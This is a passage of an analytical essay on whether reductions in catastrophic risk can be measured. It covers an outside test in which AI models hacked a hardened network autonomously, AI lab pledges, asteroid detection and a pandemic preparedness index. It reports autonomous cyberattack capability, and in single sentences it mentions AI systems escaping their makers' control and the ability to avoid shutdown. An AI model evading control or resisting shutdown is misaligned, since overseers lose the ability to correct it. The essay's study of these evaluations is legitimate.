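No human helped the models during the attacks. They tested their own guesses about where the network was weak, and wrote or fixed software when they needed it. Models attacking the institute's earlier networks had not worked this way. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, said he and his colleagues had expected the network to hold for much longer.

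Twelve successes are enough for a fairly firm conclusion about this one network. If the model's true success rate there were 78 percent, it would succeed twelve times in a row only about 5 percent of the time, so the true rate is probably higher. More runs on the same network would not show how well the model does on a different one.

The conditions also favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security staff were watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The lack of defenders may matter most. In Irregular's separate exercises, GPT-6 Astra had a perfect average score at simulated network attacks, compared with 94 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. At evasion, GPT-6 Astra scored 52 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51 percent. If the evasion exercises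 measure how well a model hides from defenders, the new model's advantage was smallest at the skill that Zero Energy did not test.

The two evaluators also differed on whether GPT-6 Astra could beat strong defences. Irregular found that it could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, but the model compromised the institute's hardened network in every attempt that ran to the end. The evaluators used different targets and may have given the model different tools or amounts of time, and the setup error may also have helped it. An official who had seen only Irregular's result might have concluded that well-defended companies were safe from this model. A model that fails one test may still succeed under other conditions or with a different tester.

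| Question | What the test showed | Who would have to find out the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model break into a hardened network by itself? | Yes, in this simulation | Testers with live defenders and other networks |
| Can an ordinary user make it do so? | Nothing, because the safeguards were off | Testers who try to get past the safeguards |
| Can other companies' models do the same? | Nothing yet | The institute, which expects to test them |
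| Is it acceptable to release the model? | Nothing directly | OpenAI, or a government with the power to decide |

OpenAI's safety rules define a "Critical" level of hacking ability, which a model reaches if, for instance, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a general instruction. In August OpenAI had said that it could not rule out this level for Astra, and it gave GPT-6.2 Astra the rating at launch. The institute's results supported the company's judgement. Outsiders, who until then had to take the company's word, therefore learned more from the test than OpenAI did, but such a check would be more useful if its results contradicted the company's judgement.

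Some of the benefit may come from network operators. The National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience. If they do, attacks get harder whichever model the attacker uses and whatever OpenAI decides. But a hospital may need months to replace old equipment, while GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about 50 dollars.

The test also bears on the most promising crux in Rosenberg and colleagues' 2023 study, which was whether testers would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Breaking into a network unaided is part of that ability. But the testers told the models in Zero Energy to break in, so the test doesn't show whether a model would ever try it on its own.

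### Calls for limits, and what companies did

Staff at AI companies have begun asking for outside control. In July 2026, more than 1,100 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI does much of the research that produces the next AI. The signers know the technology well, and a slowdown could cost some of them money. They addressed a government instead of only their employers, as the race model would predict, since a company that slows down alone loses ground.

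Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed laws requiring the leading developers to assess their models' risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators into their laboratories. The government could block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

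David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Under Wei and colleagues' definition, the truth of that charge depends on whether the laws would serve the public. Compliance costs a rich company proportionately less than a newcomer, and a wait that applied to everyone would help the leader keep its lead. But it would be odd for a company that only wanted to keep rivals out to ask for government power over its own training. The charge is hard to judge before there is a bill, because the bill's details would determine who bears the cost.

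On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (making sure the model pursues the goals its makers intend). Smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new model for research that makes AI more capable.

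The training delay is a real and expensive change in conduct. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it, and he did not attribute it to an outside test. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks. A small effect is plausible, since Anthropic's other research and everyone else's will continue. But the estimate covers only timing, and the delay could be worth more than those 2 to 3 days if the company uses the six weeks to make the model harder to steal or better behaved.

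International promises have been weaker. On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signers included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026).

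Google and Meta had signed a different set of voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The accord had no deadlines at first, but the White House published some on 3 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By the end of December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By the end of January, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

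The dates make it possible to identify a company that does nothing, which was not possible under the September text, but meeting them is little evidence of good work. Stan notes that the accord sets no deadline for completing an audit, so an auditor could start on 31 December and never finish. If a company chooses and pays its own auditor, the evidence on industry funding would suggest that the auditor also has a reason to avoid unwelcome conclusions. The accord will have achieved something if an auditor reports a serious problem and the company holds back a model because of it.

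The timing of events in 2026 suggests that alarming demonstrations influenced governments more than expert reports did. Trump's June order came after Anthropic's warning about Mythos. The August framework came a few weeks after AI agents broke into companies that nobody had told them to attack, and the September accord followed more reports of systems escaping their makers' control. Two editions of the *International AI Safety Report* had already appeared without comparable action. Expert bodies may still have helped officials understand these events.

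There is strong evidence that outsiders know more than they did, since they now have measurements of abilities that only the developers could once observe. Companies have also changed their conduct, mostly through repairs and short delays. None of this is evidence that the danger has fallen. Between April and November, models went from beating a weakly defended network to beating a hardened one in every completed run. The danger might have been greater without testing, but the ability the testers were measuring grew faster than they expected.

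## Can a fall in existential risk be measured?

People have lived with nuclear weapons since 1945 without destroying themselves. Supporters of arms control, deterrence and scientific diplomacy can all claim credit for that, but it could also be due to luck. If these efforts had halved the danger, the record so far would probably look exactly the same as if they had done nothing.

### Why survival so far is weak evidence

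Suppose that humanity faces a 0.2 percent chance of extinction each year, and that cooperation cuts it to 0.1 percent. A year without extinction has a probability of 0.998 if the cooperation failed and 0.999 if it worked. Each quiet year therefore multiplies the odds that it worked by 0.999/0.998, or about 1.001. Someone who starts undecided, at odds of 1 to 1, reaches odds of 20 to 1 after n years, where

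(0.999/0.998)ⁿ = 20, so n = ln 20 ÷ ln(0.999/0.998) ≈ 3,000.

The 81 years since 1945 would raise that person's confidence only from 50 to 52 percent. Even if cooperation had removed the risk, it would take about 1,500 years without an existential catastrophe to reach the same odds. Waiting is also a poor plan because, at the lower risk, humanity would have only a 5 percent chance of surviving the 3,000 years.

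The starting figure is open to dispute. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) concludes that the annual risk of global catastrophe exceeds 0.2 percent, using a version of the doomsday argument, which holds that a long future is less likely than it seems because it would place people alive today surprisingly early in human history. *How to Select Observers* (2020) replies that people are born into their world without anyone picking it from a range of worlds, so their existence gives no extra reason to expect a short future. A lower starting risk would make a fall harder to detect, and detecting one from 0.02 to 0.01 percent would take about 30,000 years.

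The calculation also treats survival as ordinary evidence, but as *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* points out, observers can only find that their own species has survived so far. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) uses a simple model to show how this leads people to underestimate risk. For example, if 1,000 planets each have a 50 percent chance of a catastrophe, about 500 escape it. If one in ten of the planets struck still has intelligent life afterwards, 50 more are inhabited. Only 50 of the 550 inhabited planets, or 9 percent, then have a catastrophe in their past, although the true risk was 50 percent.

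This bias is smaller for catastrophes that leave many survivors. Historians can count past pandemics, so a fall in global catastrophic risk is somewhat easier to detect than a fall in the risk of extinction.

### How astronomers count asteroids

Asteroids are a natural danger, but they are the clearest example of measurable progress against a global risk. An asteroid more than a kilometre wide could cause a worldwide catastrophe. In 1998, when the US Congress ordered NASA to search for asteroids of that size, astronomers knew of about 200, roughly 20 percent of the total, according to Astronomy's *How we track near-Earth asteroids* (2025).

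Universities, government agencies and observatories shared the work of finding asteroids. The US Air Force and NASA paid for a search at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that was the most successful in the world from 1997 to 2004. Today the Catalina Sky Survey in Arizona photographs each patch of sky four times, and software and human observers look for dots that move. They send each find to the Minor Planet Center, which posts it so that other observatories can track the object before it disappears from view. A NASA centre then works out whether the object could hit Earth.

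Astronomers estimate how many asteroids they have missed much as a biologist would estimate the number of fish in a lake. If you tag and release every fish you catch, and after a month 90 percent of your catch already has tags, you have probably caught about 90 percent of the fish. That estimate would be too high if some fish were unusually hard to catch. Dark asteroids and those that appear close to the Sun are similarly hard to detect, so astronomers use computer models to correct for them.

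| Width | Likely damage | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 km | Global | About 95% |
| 140 m to 1 km | Regional or continental | About 40% |
| 45 to 140 m | Local | About 10% |

These shares come from *From Earth's Harshest Landscapes to Lunar Horizons* (2026). For the largest group, NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) lists 874 found and an estimated 50 still to find. The European Space Agency's *Newsletter December 2026* (2026) gives a total of 43,227 known near-Earth asteroids of every size at the start of December 2026.

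The search also lowered the expected number of deaths from asteroids. The National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) puts it at more than 1,000 a year before the survey and about 91 a year with 85 percent of the largest asteroids found. These figures are averages over many thousands of years, and in nearly all of those years asteroids would kill few people or none.

The estimate fell without any change in the asteroids' paths, because astronomers found that none of the large ones they had catalogued would hit Earth within a century. Changed assumptions can also lower an estimate. Open Philanthropy's *Detection of Near-Earth Asteroids* (2013) cites an older estimate of 3,000 deaths a year. Scientists cut it to 1,000 because they revised the number of large asteroids and the size needed for global damage, not because of the search.

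### What DART measured

Cataloguing asteroids makes people safer only if they can do something about a dangerous one. On 26 September 2022 NASA tested one option by crashing DART, a 580-kilogram spacecraft, into Dimorphos, an asteroid 151 metres wide that orbits a larger one called Didymos. Neither threatened Earth. Dimorphos had taken about 12 hours to complete an orbit, and the crash shortened this by 33 minutes.

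Makadia, Chesley and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Direct detection of an asteroid’s heliocentric deflection* that the crash also slowed the pair's motion around the Sun by 11.7 ± 1.3 micrometres per second. Debris flying off Dimorphos roughly doubled the spacecraft's push. NASA credits part of this result to volunteer astronomers, who timed 22 occasions when the asteroid passed in front of a star.

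Models had predicted a smaller deflection than NASA's spacecraft produced when it hit the asteroid Dimorphos. Astronomy Now's *NASA’s spacecraft impact left stadium-sized crater in asteroid, ESA’s Hera reveals* (2026) reports that the European spacecraft Hera arrived in November 2026 and found a crater almost as wide as Dimorphos. The asteroid was now tumbling, and hundreds of boulders surrounded it and Didymos, the larger asteroid it orbits. Hera's measurements should help engineers work out how hard to hit another asteroid.

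DART is good evidence that people can move a small asteroid, but much weaker evidence that they can move a large one. The astronomer David Jewitt estimates that giving an asteroid ten times larger the same tiny deflection would take 1,000 such spacecraft. No spacecraft is standing by, and officials acknowledged in February 2026 that humanity had no way to deflect the untracked asteroids that could demolish a city (The Washington Times, 2026).

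### Why dangerous technologies have no catalogue

Asteroids already exist, follow predictable orbits and don't change course in response to being observed. *Earth is safe from a devastating asteroid impact for 1,000 years (probably)* ranks the known kilometre-sized asteroids by their chance of hitting Earth over the next 1,000 years.

Nobody can list the AI systems or engineered viruses of the next 1,000 years, because people haven't invented them yet. The fish-tagging method also fails if the fish learn to avoid the net, and weapon makers similarly hide their work and can switch methods when inspectors discover the first one.

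Inspectors can count nuclear warheads, but the chance of a war also depends on what a few leaders would do in a crisis. Ozone loss was easier to track because scientists could measure the damage while it was still partial. If humanity lost a war against a runaway AI system, there might be no gradual damage to measure beforehand.

### Substitutes and how they mislead

Without a direct measure, people use indicators that ought to move with the risk. Near misses are an obvious choice because they happen more often than catastrophes, but the number recorded also depends on how hard people look. ESA's list of asteroids with some chance of hitting Earth grew from 1,894 to 2,221 between its January and December 2026 newsletters. Astronomers catalogued about 2,700 more asteroids in that time, which is a much more likely explanation for the growth than an increase in the danger from asteroids.

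Small counts also make it hard to tell whether risk has fallen. Astronomers spotted four small asteroids before they hit Earth in 2024 and none in 2025. ESA's *Newsletter January 2026* (2026) attributes the difference to chance and notes that two of the three closest near misses ever detected came in 2025.

With technology, the chance that a near miss leads to disaster can change. Suppose that a country has ten false warnings of nuclear attack a year, and that one in 10,000 would lead to war. Better radar cuts the false warnings to five. The risk halves if nothing else changes, but officers who see fewer false warnings may trust each one more. If that doubles the chance that a false warning leads to war, the yearly risk is the same as before, even though there are half as many near misses.

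The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, scores countries on how well they prevent, detect and respond to epidemics, and on their health systems, compliance with international norms and general vulnerability. When Covid-19 followed, researchers could test these preparedness scores unusually directly by checking whether countries with high scores had fewer deaths.

In early studies, scores on the Global Health Security Index did not predict how well countries handled COVID-19. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found no correlation between the score and either deaths or the time countries took to detect the disease. According to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, most published tests concluded that the index had failed, and several found more deaths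 in countries with higher scores.

Later studies found different results. *The Global Health Security Index* (Goldschmidt, 2022) compared index scores with death rates in major European Union countries and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores tended to have higher death rates (a correlation of 0.52, on a scale from −1 to 1). There was no correlation by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to have lower death rates.

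The answer also changes after adjusting for differences in death reporting and age. A well-prepared country may record more of its deaths, and rich countries tend to have older populations, who are more likely to die of Covid-19. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* adjusted for both. The table shows how death rates differed with each 10 percent increase in index score, 300 days after a country's first reported case. A ratio below 1 means a lower death rate.

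| Deaths counted | Ratio | Uncertainty interval |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | 1.03 | 0.93 to 1.14 |
| Adjusted for missing records | 0.93 | 0.83 to 1.04 |
| Adjusted for missing records and age | 0.90 | 0.81 to 1.00 |

The adjustments are sensible, and the corrected result is probably nearer the truth than the raw one. But the interval only just reaches 1, and the puzzle was already well known when this study appeared, so the adjustments could have been chosen because they solve it. The index therefore seems to have had some value in predicting Covid-19 deaths, though not much. Nobody has tested it against an engineered pathogen.

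Forecasts of a risk can fall even when the danger hasn't changed. In early 2025 astronomers put the chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth as high as 1 in 33, then soon ruled out a collision after further tracking, though the asteroid's path had not changed. Technological risks can't be tracked this way, and in the 2022 persuasion tournament experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely after months of discussion. A change in the average forecast might therefore reflect only a change in who answered. A survey of methods for estimating such risks, in the anthology edited by Beard and Hobson, concludes that none is perfect and recommends using several and stating their limits openly.

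Counts of laws and pledges are the easiest figures to collect and probably the least informative. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90 percent of near-Earth objects wider than 140 metres by 2020. This law would have counted as a success in a tally of policies, but by 2025 astronomers had found only about 45 percent of the objects. One reason was a lack of funding. Open Philanthropy reported in 2013 that the search was getting about 20 million dollars a year and would need about 50 million a year to reach the goal even by 2030.

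### Evaluations that could do better

The 2005 target that Congress set for NASA specified an asteroid size, the share to be found and a deadline, so anyone could see that NASA had missed it. Targets set in advance stop people from redefining success afterwards. They work best when the quantity measured is clearly connected to the danger, as the number of undiscovered large asteroids is.

Process tracing suits single decisions. The investigator reconstructs events step by step and looks for evidence that would be expected under one explanation but not under the others. Suppose a ministry tightens its laboratory rules three months after receiving a report from scientists. If the archives contain the same rules in a draft written before the scientists contacted anyone, the report did not prompt them. If the new rules repeat an unusual mistake from the report, officials almost certainly used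 it. The method needs good records, and for Pugwash, missing Soviet documents left the main question unresolved.

Comparing similar cases with and without cooperation gives a better estimate of what cooperation changed. But organisers usually go where officials are already willing to listen, and those places would have done better anyway. When a charity receives twenty equally good proposals and can afford only ten, evaluators could make a fairer comparison by following all twenty.

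Researchers can also run randomised trials on single steps between knowledge and a smaller danger. They could, for instance, offer free expert reviewers to 100 of 200 DNA suppliers, chosen at random, then send disguised test orders to all 200. If 70 of the suppliers offered help stopped the order and 50 of the others did, the offer changed the behaviour of about 20 suppliers in every 100. NASA's DART mission also tested a single step, the final one, on an asteroid that threatened nobody, though it had no comparison group.

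Such a trial doesn't measure the other links. If each of the four held half the time, independently of the others, strengthening one from 50 to 70 percent would raise the chance that all four hold from 6.25 to 8.75 percent. An attacker could also move on to one of the 30 suppliers that still failed. But the trial could give an answer within a year or two instead of 3,000 years.

### Do a few large successes outweigh everything else?

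If a few successes do nearly all the good, as defenders of studying Pugwash argue, then evaluations of typical projects can mislead. Suppose a charity funds 100 projects, of which 99 achieve nothing and one lowers the chance of human extinction by 1 in 100,000. With 8 billion people alive, the successful project saves an expected 80,000 lives, or 800 per project funded.

An evaluator who examined 20 of the projects at random would have an 80 percent chance of missing the one that worked and therefore reporting an average of zero. If the sample included it, the evaluator would report 4,000 lives per project, five times the true average. That average determines whether the money was well spent, but a small sample is a poor way to estimate it.

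Asteroid impacts do follow this pattern. The National Research Council cites a simulation in which three quarters of impacts killed nobody, yet before the survey a few very large asteroids accounted for most of the expected deaths. Someone who studied only typical impacts would have thought the danger trivial. Astronomers can defend their claim because they have counted the large asteroids and estimated how often these strike, but nobody has a comparable count of large successes in cooperation.

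This argument is very hard to refute. If one project in 100 succeeds, a run of 100 projects will all fail 37 percent of the time. It takes about 300 failures in a row to cast serious doubt on that success rate, and about 30,000 if supporters claim only one success in 10,000. A worthless programme could therefore keep using this argument to justify its funding.

Large failures count as well, and people who look only for the biggest successes would miss them. If another of the 100 projects raised the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, perhaps by publishing a warning that made a rival laboratory hurry, the average benefit would be zero.

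The argument is a fair reply to anyone who dismisses cooperation because most workshops lead nowhere, but it gives no reason to think that a particular programme includes a large success. A funder who relies on it should be able to name at least one such success, trace how it happened and estimate its counterfactual effect, and should search just as hard for projects that did serious harm.
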